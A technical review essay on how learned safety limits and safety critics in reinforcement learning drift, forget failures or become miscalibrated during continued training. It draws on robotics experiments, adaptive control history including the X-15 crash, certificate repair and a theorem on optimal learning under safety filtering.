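Errors in the limit can also go unnoticed when the policy behaves well. A policy that proposes 5.5 at this state has no critical actions there, so it would stop safely even if the limit permitted everything. Its runs therefore provide no evidence about whether the limit would prevent a worse policy from acting unsafely.

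Continuing to fit the limit partly solves the problem. Massiani and colleagues show that a machine that follows its policy keeps taking wrongly permitted actions until the limit excludes them. But in this example, the limit would exclude 3 m/s² only after the vehicle had hit the wall. Such a crash is acceptable in a simulator. The approach also assumes that further fitting reliably improves the limit, which can fail to happen in at least three ways.

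### Failures disappear from the data

Training programs usually store recorded transitions in a replay buffer and draw small batches from it to adjust the network. When the buffer is full, new records replace old ones. As the policy improves, fewer of the new records contain failures.

Suppose that each batch has 256 records and that, early in training, one record in 20 comes from shortly before a fall. An average batch contains about 13 such records. If the policy later falls a hundred times less often, and newer records have replaced the early ones, about 88% of batches contain none. The program keeps adjusting the safety critic to fit ordinary walking. Because the same weights determine the critic's output for every state, these adjustments can make its predictions about falls worse, which researchers call forgetting.

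Ju and colleagues give this as a reason for using two buffers when they train their critic for a four-legged robot. One buffer holds transitions that were not followed by a fall, and the other holds those that were. For a batch of B records, the program draws

B_safe = ρ·B, rounded down

B_unsafe = B − B_safe

where ρ is a fixed fraction. With ρ = 0.5, every batch of 256 contains 128 unsafe records, however rarely the robot now falls. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) had already recommended separate buffers for the same reason, and Zhang and colleagues keep earlier unsafe and near-boundary transitions in their training data.

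The two buffers can make the critic overestimate risk. If unsafe states now make up one in 2,000 of those the robot visits but half of each batch, the critic will overestimate the odds of a fall by a factor of about 2,000. A state with a true risk of 0.1% would get an estimate of about 67%. An engineer could correct for this by adding ln(2,000), or about 7.6, to the critic's safety score. But the right correction depends on how often the robot falls, which changes during training, so a threshold that suited an early policy may be much too cautious for a later one.

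Records of old failures can also go out of date. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trained a safety critic on a smaller buffer of recent records because this seemed to estimate failure probabilities better in practice. Which records to keep depends on what the critic predicts, so this choice doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to keep old failures.

Ju and colleagues' critic predicts whether the robot will fall under the policy that produced the records. An early policy may have fallen after a stumble that the current policy would survive, so the old label makes the limit too cautious. Zhang and colleagues' critic instead predicts the harm that would follow if the robot took the best available actions, and learns this from single transitions. A record that one second of braking slowed the vehicle from 20 to 16 m/s stays true whichever policy was driving. Such records go out of date only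 when the machine or its surroundings change, so the case for keeping them is stronger.

Without such a memory, the limit may fail repeatedly. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Lipton and colleagues, who found that learning agents tend to return periodically to dangerous states after forgetting them. Each return produces new records of failure, the network relearns the danger from them, and the policy avoids those states until the new records disappear too.

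### The filter determines what the data can show

While a filter is running, the machine takes only the actions the filter permits. The records therefore don't show what would have happened after a rejected action, which makes some errors very hard to correct.

Suppose engineers fitted the vehicle's limit on wet roads, and it requires 50 m at 20 m/s. The roads are now dry and 33.3 m would be enough, but the filter never lets the vehicle come closer than 50 m at that speed. Every new run ends in a safe stop. These runs confirm that 50 m is enough but can't show that 35 m would be, so a critic trained only on whether each run ended in a crash gets no evidence for relaxing the limit. If the limit were too short instead, a crash would reveal it.

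The limit can also become too permissive. A network's prediction for a rejected action with no recent records depends on the records of similar actions. After a long period of filtering, nearly all of these are safe, so the prediction may drift towards "safe" until the filter permits the action.

The way engineers store filtered actions can make this worse. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that a policy trained with a filter on in effect learns in an environment the filter keeps safe, rather than the real one. When the filter changes an action, the program can store either the action the policy proposed or the one the machine carried out. Some learning algorithms need the proposed action, while others can use either. Storing the proposed action is reasonable when engineers train only the policy and will always run it behind the same filter.

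But fitting the limit to the same records would be a serious mistake. Suppose that at 34 m and 20 m/s the policy proposes to coast, and the filter brakes at 4 m/s² instead. A tenth of a second later the vehicle is at 32.0 m and 19.6 m/s, just inside the safe set. If the program stores this as "coasted, and remained safe", a critic trained on the record will learn that coasting from 34 m is safe, and will permit the action that the filter prevented. To avoid this, engineers have to record the action the vehicle took, and preferably the proposed action as well.

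*Safety Filtering While Training* also warns that a policy may come to depend on the filter and do badly without it. A gap in the limit can let unsafe actions through the filter, and such a policy may have learned little about avoiding them. Ju and colleagues reduce this dependence by adding a term to the policy's training that encourages actions the filter will not need to change.

Engineers can collect the missing data by deliberately trying some of the rejected actions, ideally in simulation. Nakamura and colleagues did this inside a learned world model, which let them add the task policy's actions to the critic's data without spilling real sweets. But if the world model was trained only on filtered runs, its predictions about rejected actions are also guesses.

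### Training finds the gaps in a limit

A policy trained to maximise reward will tend to learn any high-reward shortcut that the limit wrongly permits. In Zhang and colleagues' method, for instance, safety affects the policy only through the filter. The task reward has no term for safety, so when the filter permits a dangerous action, the reward doesn't penalise the danger.

There is also a statistical reason to expect training to find such errors. Many algorithms use a cost critic, a network that estimates the total future cost Q of an action, where cost measures violations of a safety rule. When the estimated cost is too high, training moves the policy towards actions with a lower estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, choosing the lowest one favours those that happen to be too low. For random errors ε with an average of zero,

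E[ min over a of (Q(s, a) + ε) ] ≤ min over a of Q(s, a)

Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate is 12 only if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 8, so the lower estimate averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate averages about 8.004, so the bias grows with the number of actions.

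The bias can also accumulate. The program trains the estimate for each state on the estimate for the next state, so an error at one step passes back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bias of 0.1 per step can add up to nearly 10.

Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in two established algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, by comparing the critics' estimates with the true costs, which they averaged over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently and substantially too low in several simulated environments. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made the same comparison over 100 episodes for another algorithm, SAC-Lag. They also found severe underestimates, and the policy often broke its safety constraint.

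Wu and colleagues point out that such errors matter more for costs than for rewards. If every reward estimate is too high by the same amount, the best action still looks best. But the program compares the cost estimate with a fixed threshold, so even a small uniform error can make an unacceptable policy look acceptable. Likewise, if a network underestimates every stopping distance by 2 m, it still ranks the vehicle's options correctly, but the safety limit is 2 m too short.

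The two studies give strong evidence that learned cost estimates are often too low during training, because separate groups ran the policies and found this error in three algorithms. Their evidence about the cause is weaker. A critic that lags behind a policy whose costs are rising would also produce estimates that are too low. Both groups reduced violations by raising the cost estimates, but higher estimates would make a policy more careful whatever caused the original error.

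These experiments also concern cost critics in simulation, with constraints that allow some total cost, so they don't directly show a policy exploiting a filter meant to prevent every failure. A more direct test would compare the limit's errors on the actions that a trained policy chooses with its errors on random actions in the same states. If the limit wrongly permitted the policy's actions much more often than the random ones, that would be clear evidence of exploitation.

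The remedies mostly make the critic more pessimistic. Wu and colleagues train an ensemble of networks, as Ju and colleagues do, and use

Q_cautious = average prediction + k·(standard deviation of the predictions)

If five networks predict costs of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so with k = 2 the cautious estimate is 10 + 2 × 1.4 = 12.8. In the experiments, this gave an approximate upper bound on the true cost, but it also ruled out some good policies. The researchers therefore added a technique that steadies training near a good policy. This brings the networks' predictions closer together, which shrinks the extra margin.

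*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to predict a higher probability of failure for actions that the current policy would choose and a lower one for actions in the replay buffer. The critic's predictions are therefore most pessimistic for actions that the policy favours but the machine has rarely tried.

Gao and colleagues instead keep a memory of states in which the machine incurred a cost. When the machine comes near one of them, the program adds an extra cost

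c = √( sum over nearby remembered states of ξ/(distance² + ξ) )

with ξ = 0.001. Before the square root, a remembered state adds 1 if the machine is in exactly that state, but only 0.09 at a distance of 0.1, so the warning is very local. The memory holds unsafe states from the previous version of the policy, and each update may change the policy only slightly, so that the memory stays relevant. This significantly reduced violations, with rewards similar to those of other methods. However, it can't warn about a danger that the machine has never met.

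Reusing reward code for costs, a common programming habit, can make the problem worse. To avoid overestimating rewards, many algorithms train two critics and use the lower estimate. When applied to costs, the same code always selects the more optimistic critic. The program should use the higher estimate for costs.

### Adaptive control had a similar problem

Engineers have been adjusting controllers during operation since the 1950s, and they learned that the adjustments could go wrong even when the machine seemed to be running well. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field, known as adaptive control, to autopilots for aircraft whose behaviour changed greatly with speed and altitude. An early method, the MIT rule, changes a parameter θ according to

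dθ/dt = −k·e·(∂e/∂θ)

where e is the difference between the actual and desired output and k sets the speed of adjustment. This is gradient descent, which is also the basis of neural network training. Engineers found that the rule could make a machine unstable, especially when there was a delay between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. They then developed rules with proofs of stability, but disturbances and details missing from the model could still defeat them.

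Brian Anderson (2005) explains one such failure in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and Their Resolution*. It can be illustrated with a vehicle on cruise control. Let v be its speed and u its throttle setting, and suppose that

dv/dt = b·u − c·v

Here b is the effect of the throttle and c is the effect of drag. With a constant throttle u, the vehicle settles at a speed of (b/c)·u. If b = 4 and c = 0.1, half throttle gives 20 m/s.

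Records of steady driving determine only the ratio b/c, which is 40. The estimates b̂ = 8 and ĉ = 0.2 fit these records as well as the true values do, and so do b̂ = −4 and ĉ = −0.1. Small measurement errors can therefore move the two estimates far from their true values without making the predictions noticeably worse.

The controller, however, needs the separate values. Suppose that engineers want any error in speed to shrink at a rate d. For a target speed r, the controller sets

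u = [ (ĉ − d)·v + d·r ] / b̂

If the estimates have the right ratio, then bĉ/b̂ = c, and putting this throttle setting into the equation for the real vehicle gives

dv/dt = (b·d/b̂)·(r − v)

In control terms, the system has a pole at −bd/b̂ instead of the intended −d. With d = 0.5 and b̂ = 8, the vehicle corrects its speed half as fast as intended. With b̂ = 0.4, the intended correction becomes ten times too fast, which a real engine may not be able to follow. If b̂ has the wrong sign, the pole is positive and the system is unstable. For b̂ = −4, any difference from the target speed doubles every 1.4 seconds.

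Once the speed starts to swing, the records again contain enough information to separate b from c. The estimates improve and the speed steadies, but then the estimates start to drift again. Engineers call these occasional periods of instability "bursting". The cycle resembles the periodic failures of learning agents that forget a danger, because in both cases smooth operation removes the data needed for stability.

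To prevent bursting, engineers can require persistent excitation, which means that the machine's inputs keep varying enough to identify every unknown parameter. For the cruise control, let φ be the column of the two signals v and u. In every period of length T, the data must satisfy

∫ φ·φᵀ dt ≥ ε·I

for some fixed ε above zero, where I is the identity matrix. At a steady 20 m/s and half throttle, φ·φᵀ is always the matrix with rows (400, 10) and (10, 0.25). Its determinant is 400·0.25 − 10² = 0, so the condition fails however long the vehicle drives.

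Briefly cutting the throttle from 0.5 to 0.25 gives the missing information. The real vehicle slows at 1 m/s², while a model with b̂ = 8 and ĉ = 0.2 predicts 2 m/s². Such tests have to continue as long as the program updates its estimates, and they make the ride less smooth. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how Alexander Feldbaum recognised this conflict around 1960. A controller has to probe an uncertain system to learn about it and act cautiously to keep it stable, but too much of either interferes with the other.

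Engineers can instead change the updating rule. They can stop updating when the error is no larger than the measurement noise, keep b̂ within a range known to be possible, or pull the estimates gently towards trusted values. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, which discourages extreme values in a network's weights. Engineers could take similar precautions with a learned limit, for instance by not refitting it when new runs contain nothing near its edge, or by forbidding any update that relaxes it without new evidence from near the edge.

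Anderson also warns that a model identified under one controller may fail under another. Suppose the engine responds to the throttle half a second late. With a controller that corrects the speed at a rate of 0.5, the delay matters little, so a model that omits it may fit the recorded data well. If engineers use that model to design a controller ten times as fast, the delay makes the real vehicle oscillate more and more strongly.

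A common precaution is to change the controller in small steps and check the model after each one. This also makes sense for a learned limit, but it doesn't remove the risk. In the braking example, changing the policy's proposal by only 0.1 m/s² made the filter select a fatal action.

### The X-15 crash

On 15 November 1967, the experimental rocket plane X-15-3 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the first and only fatal aerospace accident involving a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That system, the MH-96, kept raising its gains, which set how strongly it reacted to errors, until it detected signs of instability, and then lowered them.

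During the climb, an onboard experiment caused an electrical disturbance. The aircraft later drifted sideways and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin into an upside-down dive, and the MH-96 then swung the control surfaces rapidly back and forth. Accounts broadly agree on this final oscillation but differ on how far the adaptive system was responsible for the earlier loss of control.

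In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 couldn't compensate, and the simulation reproduced most of the events of the crash. But the 80% was an assumption, and the simulation didn't reproduce the recovery from the spin. In their later paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they say only that the interaction between the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

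Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, put more weight on the electrical fault, a confusing display and the ground controllers' failure to abort the flight. They conclude that the MH-96's oscillations produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft, but think the oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched the system off when he took manual control. They also doubt an early suggestion that he was disoriented, and found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments.

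The MH-96 adjusted its gains directly and did not estimate quantities such as b and c, so the crash is a poor example of wandering estimates. It is better evidence that a self-adjusting controller can make an emergency worse.

### Where the comparison with adaptive control stops

The parameters b and c are properties of the vehicle, not safety limits, so the comparison is closest for a derived limit that contains an estimated quantity. For example, if a program keeps re-estimating the deceleration a in the stopping distance v²/(2a) from gentle driving, its data don't show how hard the vehicle can brake, and the estimate can drift much as b̂ does. Engineers can then apply the old remedies for drift almost directly, such as scheduling regular brake tests.

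A safety critic is harder to protect because when its limit moves, the change may be a correction rather than an error. The critic may also have thousands of weights, and engineers have no simple test like the two-by-two matrix for checking whether their data determines the edge of the safe set.

The necessary data is also more dangerous to collect. The cruise control only has to ease off the throttle for a few seconds to separate b from c, but a machine has to go near the edge of a safe set, and sometimes beyond it, to find that edge without a model. Engineers who can't risk that on real hardware have to rely on simulation, a model that predicts where the edge is, or failures recorded earlier.

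## What experiments on continued training have found

Few published experiments measure drift directly, which would require comparing a learned limit's errors before and after further training. Most give the controller a fixed safety rule and test whether it still obeys the rule after learning something new.

### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) compared eight training methods on three simulated robots. HalfCheetah has two legs and earns reward for running forwards, but must stay below 3.21 m/s. After every million training steps it loses a leg or gets one back, so over eight phases it returns to conditions it has already met. Ant has four legs, loses the front or back pair in the same way, and must stay below 2.62 m/s. The third robot is an arm that trains for two million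 steps each on closing a tap, pushing a button and closing a drawer, then repeats the sequence. It must not tip a coffee mug that stands between it and its target.

The safety rule never changes within a sequence. A running robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step above its speed limit, and the arm's cost depends on how far the mug tilts. The methods can incur some cost as long as they keep the average low.

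The methods differ in how they treat cost and past experience:

- PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ignores the cost.
- Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) makes small updates that it predicts will keep the expected cost within a budget.
- PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID penalise cost, and raise the penalty when the robot exceeds the budget.
- Experience replay takes half of its training data from earlier phases.
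- PPO+EWC adds elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks.
- Safe EWC does the same, and also subtracts five times the cost from the reward.
- CF-EWC gives less protection to weights associated with high costs.

For EWC, the program saves the network's weights θ* at the end of each task. During later tasks it adds a penalty to the training loss:

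(λ/2) · sum over weights i of Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Fᵢ measures how strongly weight i affected the probabilities of the actions the robot took in the old task. With λ = 13, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.065 to the loss if Fᵢ is 1, but only 0.00065 if Fᵢ is 0.01. The network can therefore still learn by changing weights that had little effect on those probabilities.

To measure forgetting, the researchers compared the average reward when the robot left a task with its average reward when it returned. They divided the loss by the amount the robot had gained in learning the task. For example, a robot that improved from 0 to 2,000 and came back at 824 would score 0.588. HalfCheetah's results, averaged over its three conditions and five random seeds (repeated runs with different random choices), were:

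| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |

CPO had a low cost and forgot the most, but its safety constraints may not be the reason, since the other two constrained methods forgot about as much as unconstrained PPO. CPO also uses a different underlying algorithm and had a larger network, and on Ant it learned faster than the others, so its performance had further to fall at each change. Safe EWC had the lowest cost, but its costs varied so much between runs and conditions that the difference between it and CPO could be due to chance.

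The forgetting score also measures reward, not safety. On HalfCheetah, CPO forgot how to run well but did not break the speed limit much. A robot that has forgotten how to run is slow, so forgetting can lower its safety cost. PPO's total cost was about 20,000 with both legs, but about 900 without the front leg and 1,200 without the back one. Experience replay also had a low cost, mostly because the robot learned to run badly.

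The arm is a better test because clumsy movements can tip a mug. When the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, CPO's violations spiked, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They spiked again when the arm returned to the button task. The first spike may only mean that CPO had not yet learned to avoid the mug on the way to a new target. The second is better evidence of forgetting, since the arm had already practised the button task for two million steps.

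Safe EWC avoided these spikes but completed 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. Its average cost over the three tasks was lower, at about 25,000 against 69,000. On the button task, however, its total cost was about 42,000, five times CPO's, so avoiding a spike at the change did not make it safer over the whole task. In another comparison, costs rose at the start of tasks for every method plotted, including Safe EWC.

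An earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025), tested CPO, PPO+EWC and Safe EWC on the two running robots, also with five seeds. On an intact HalfCheetah, CPO lost 47% of its reward between visits and Safe EWC lost 20%, at similar costs. PPO+EWC lost 26%, but its cost was more than 30 times CPO's. These results agree with the 2026 results but aren't fully independent of them. Both papers report the same costs and rewards for CPO on Ant, down to the standard deviations, so the later one seems to reuse those runs.

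In both studies, the simulator measured speed or tilt exactly, and the limit didn't have to be learned. The controller just became less reliable at following the rule. The spikes are therefore a good argument for enforcing a limit with a separate filter, which would still check each action after the policy had stopped following the rule. They are only indirect evidence about the drift of an estimated limit, because although a safety critic can also lose what it has learned, these experiments didn't train one to serve as a limit.

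### Measurements of a learned limit

*Learning to be Safe* offers the closest comparison of a frozen safety critic with an updated one. It trained a simulated walking robot, Minitaur, with and without continued training of the critic. With continued training, the robot fell less often on average while it was first learning to walk. When it later had to learn to walk faster, it earned significantly more reward because the critic was less pessimistic. This supports updating the limit, but falls and reward are indirect measures of the critic's accuracy, since a robot may also fall less because its policy has improved.

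*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) also found too much caution. It trained a policy and its cost estimates on a fixed set of records, then continued training with new experience. For a long time the policy's cost stayed far below the permitted level while its reward hardly improved. The paper attributes this to old cost estimates that were inaccurate for the states and actions the policy now encountered. Some methods that learn from fixed records deliberately raise the estimated cost of actions missing from them, which would produce this kind of error. The studies of CPO, PID Lagrangian and SAC-Lag described earlier found estimated costs that were too low, so continued training can evidently start with a limit that is wrong in either direction.

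Ju and colleagues measured a critic's errors and found that it missed more falls on uneven ground than on flat ground. They tested the same critic on both, so the result doesn't show how further training affects a critic.

*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared a reward critic's estimates with the exact values for the policy throughout further training. Safety critics need the same kind of measurement. A critic trained from scratch had smaller errors than one carried over from the earlier training, which kept much of its old bias. If the same holds for safety critics, keeping an old one is not necessarily safer. However, a new safety critic would have no information about past failures, so the machine would need another limit until the critic had learned enough.

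### Repairing a certificate after a warning

*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) comes closest to measuring a learned limit before and after retraining. A simulated delivery drone had to reach its destination while avoiding 1,024 other drones. The experiment started with a policy and a neural barrier function that another program had trained together, and the repair program had no access to the equations of motion.

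A monitor observed the drone every tenth of a second during 1,000 flights. It issued a warning if the drone entered an unsafe state or the barrier function broke one of its conditions. Without equations, it estimated the rate of change of h from two successive observations and checked whether

[h(next state) − h(present state)]/0.1 + h(present state) ≥ 0

This is the barrier condition with α = 1. For example, if h falls from 2.0 to 1.7 in a tenth of a second, it is falling at 3 per second, faster than the permitted 2, so the monitor issues a warning even though the drone hasn't hit anything. The program then retrains both networks on the states that caused warnings.

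Yu and colleagues measured the results over 50 further flights:

| Share of flight time | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Drone outside the unsafe set | 93.99% | 99.13% |
| Barrier function non-negative | 87.03% | 100.00% |
| Condition on its rate of change met | 45.38% | 90.66% |

A simpler monitor that reacted only to unsafe states raised the first figure to just 96.61%, although it collected more states for retraining (878 compared with 548). A third monitor, which was designed to predict violations, raised the figure for the condition on the rate of change to 91.67%. Warnings about the barrier function therefore seem more useful for retraining than failures alone.

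But these figures don't show that the repaired limit was accurate. A barrier function should be negative in every unsafe state. After the repair it was non-negative throughout the flights, yet the drone spent 0.87% of the time in the unsafe set, so the function must have classified those unsafe states as safe. A function with the same positive value everywhere would score 100% on the last two rows. The training penalised positive values in unsafe states, but the table doesn't measure how well that worked.

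In a second test, with a ship among 32 others, the researchers kept the policy fixed and retrained only the barrier function. Two rounds of repair, using 15,000 and then 20,000 monitored runs, greatly reduced the number of violated conditions. Because the policy didn't change, this is clearer evidence that retraining can make a certificate better satisfy its own conditions. The test doesn't show what happens when the policy later learns a new task.

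Yu and colleagues say that their method guarantees nothing about the repaired networks and could in principle make a policy worse, although they never saw this happen. They recommend it for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time. Many of the method's warnings come after the drone is already in danger, so retraining has to happen where mistakes are acceptable. The method therefore suits retraining in simulation, with an independent check before the new limit goes into service.

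### Freezing the limit or protecting the weights

Freezing a limit prevents further training from changing it, but also preserves its mistakes. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trained several safety policies in advance and used them to rescue a simulated pole on a cart while another policy explored. There were no failures in three runs with one safety policy, but more than 25 with the worst. All the failures the researchers analysed happened after the safety policy had taken over, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. The researchers suggest continuing to train the safety policy during exploration. *Recovery RL* (2020) does this with both its safety critic and its recovery policy, after training them on recorded violations.

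Protecting important weights lets a network change but penalizes changes to those weights. In the experiments by Coursey and colleagues, EWC alone did not reduce HalfCheetah's forgetting, and on Ant it raised the total cost from about 9,200 to 11,100. EWC protected the weights that made the robot run well, and running well meant breaking the speed limit. CF-EWC was designed to correct this by giving less protection to weights linked to violations, but its costs were almost the same as those of PPO+EWC. Safe EWC had much lower costs because it included safety in the reward.

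In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) first trained a robot's policy safely across varied simulated conditions, then let it adapt on the real robot while penalising changes to important weights. According to the survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), this reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control in the conditions tested. The result is encouraging for safety rules that allow occasional violations, but average costs are weaker evidence about rules the robot must never break.

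A penalty can always lose to a large enough reward. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, replace it with a boundary that the weights may not cross. They apply a method from Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, which finds a region of weights in which every possible network meets a given specification. The program calculates a permitted range for each weight:

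θᵢ* − αᵢ ≤ θᵢ ≤ θᵢ* + αᵢ

If a training step moves a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the nearest end. The program uses interval arithmetic to prove that the whole region is safe, as some certificate verifiers do, but with intervals for the weights as well. In a state with three safe actions, for example, proving that their combined probability is always above 3/4 is enough. At least one of them must then have a probability above 1/4, and any unsafe action must have a probability below 1/4, so a controller that picks the most probable action picks a safe one.

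Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid in which a simulated walker has to reach a goal without falling into holes. They trained policies on one arrangement of holes, retrained them on another, and then tested them on the first. After ordinary retraining, only one policy in ten was still safe on the old grid. With EWC, six in ten were safe, and with the bounded weights all ten were. Every retrained policy reached the goal on the new grid.

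The policies retrained in the ordinary way still chose a safe action in 88% of the states beside a hole. Most of them failed, though, because one mistake on the walker's route is enough to fail.

The guarantee requires a complete list of unsafe actions and a finite number of states, so it doesn't yet suit a walking robot. Performance on the new task dropped somewhat on a larger grid. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the permitted region contains a policy that can do the new task. Like the other experiments with fixed rules, this one protects a controller's compliance with known labels. Engineers could in principle protect a safety critic by requiring every permitted version to reject a stored set of failures, but this would not prevent new errors on cases outside that set.

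### Reusing an earlier proof

When engineers retrain a neural certificate, a program can try reusing the way the old proof divided the problem into cases to verify the new network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that this made verification 2.4 times as fast on average and up to 43 times as fast.

The time saved by reusing old verification results depends on how much the network has changed. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that many old results may still hold after a small change, but often don't after a large one, and trying to reuse them then can even add work. This favours frequent, small updates to a limit, each verified before use. These speed-ups are for general network properties, so they may differ for barrier functions.

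Of these remedies, re-verification gives the strongest assurance about an updated limit, because its proof holds however training changed the network. But like the original proof, it is only as reliable as the model of the machine.

### When the machine wears out

Wear is a good reason not to keep any limit fixed forever. As the vehicle's brakes wear, a fixed limit becomes too short, whether engineers derived it or estimated it, just as a dry-road limit does in the rain. Coursey and colleagues likewise mention the gradual wear of a Mars rover's parts as a reason for controllers to keep learning.

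Their experiments, however, remove whole legs. In the 2025 study, Coursey and colleagues found that a single policy could learn to handle every condition when the changes were milder, such as different mass or friction. Ordinary wear may therefore require less relearning than the leg-removal results suggest. But a policy can keep running well while its safety margin disappears, so the limit may still need to change.

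*Neural Barriers* (2026) reports physical trials of a safety limit that adapts to the machine. A network learned the difference between the model's predictions and the measured motion, and the controller used the network's output in a barrier condition. The machine could pass closer to obstacles than with a robust barrier, and it broke the safety condition much less than with another adaptive method. Without earlier training, the network needed about 35 seconds before its predictions closely matched the measurements, which shows why a machine needs a more cautious limit while it is still learning. The trials didn't test wear, but they show that a limit can adapt on real hardware without a critic that predicts failure directly.

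Engineers have the strongest case for updating a limit when they can identify what has changed. If a brake test measures a deceleration of 5 m/s² instead of 6, they can put the new number into the formula and leave the rest unchanged. Giving the policy a new task doesn't justify relaxing the limit, because it doesn't improve the brakes.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment needs a machine for which researchers can calculate the right answer. The braking vehicle would do, as would a pendulum or any other system small enough for a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. It could run as follows:

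1. Train a policy and a safety critic together, and save a copy of the critic.
2. Continue training the policy for a new goal, such as smoother braking, without changing the machine. Run separate versions with the frozen critic, a critic that keeps learning, one that keeps learning with protected weights or stored failures, and a derived limit.
3. At regular intervals, compare each limit with the exact answer at every grid point. Count the fatal actions it permits and the safe actions it rejects, both overall and in the current policy's critical set.
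4. Repeat the whole experiment while slowly weakening the brakes, and recalculate the exact answer as they change.

In the second step the viability kernel is fixed, so if an updated critic permits more fatal actions, that would be harmful drift. The frozen critic's overall errors can't change, but more of them may fall in the critical set as the policy changes. When the brakes weaken, the frozen critic will become too permissive unless it began with enough margin, while the updated critic must adapt quickly enough to avoid the same problem.

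The case for continued fitting would be strong if the updated critic did at least as well as the frozen one when the brakes stayed constant, and better when they were worn. If the updated critic began to permit more fatal actions while the brakes stayed constant, engineers would do better to freeze the limit and change it only after measuring a change in the machine.

The experiment would need more than five seeds. With only five, one of two equally good methods would beat the other in every run about once in 16 comparisons, and a study of eight methods makes 28 such comparisons. Twenty or more seeds would be feasible on a system this small. Researchers could then repeat the test on a simulated walking robot, replacing the exact answer with long searches for an escape from sampled states.

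## How much performance does a fixed limit cost?

A fixed limit does not drift, but many researchers expect a hard limit to slow learning and make the controller too cautious. These two possible problems have different remedies.

A fixed limit can reduce performance if its safe set is too small. Suppose the vehicle is 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s and has to stop at the wall as soon as possible without speeding up. If its limit is d ≥ v²/12, it can coast for 66.7 m, brake at 6 m/s² and arrive after 6.7 seconds. With the more cautious limit d ≥ v²/8, it has to start braking 50 m from the wall and takes 7.5 seconds. Training cannot recover the difference, because the limit rules out the faster stop.

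The filter can also reduce performance by interfering with training. When it replaces coasting with braking, the training program receives the result of braking, so the policy may not learn that coasting was a bad proposal. The policy may then perform worse than the limit allows.

### A theorem about filtered training

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that filtering need not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach. They call an action safe if it is certain to keep the machine in the viability kernel. A perfect filter φ(s, a) then meets two conditions at every state in the kernel:

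1. Whatever action the policy proposes, φ returns a safe one.
2. If the proposed action is already safe, φ leaves it unchanged.

Such a filter keeps the machine safe throughout training. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter on. If the resulting policy's value is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment, its value when run behind the same filter is within ε of the best safe controller's.

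The proof compares two equations for the value of a state. In the filtered environment, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [ R(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·E V(s′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. For the best safe controller, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe a of [ R(s, a) + γ·E V(s′) ]

At 34 m and 20 m/s, the vehicle's filter raises any proposed braking below about 4 m/s² to that level and leaves braking between that level and 6 m/s² unchanged. The vehicle can therefore carry out every safe action and no others, so both equations take the maximum over the same set. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, and the two values are equal.

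The theorem assumes that training starts inside the kernel, rewards are bounded, and the machine, rewards and filter stay the same over time. The theorem's convergence result no longer applies if engineers keep refitting the limit while the policy trains. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long training will take.

The most demanding assumption is that the filter permits every safe action. If it permits only actions that keep the machine in a smaller control invariant set, training can at best find the best policy within that set. Hunt and colleagues proved a similar result for their monitor. Under that policy, the vehicle with the limit v²/8 stops in 7.5 seconds.

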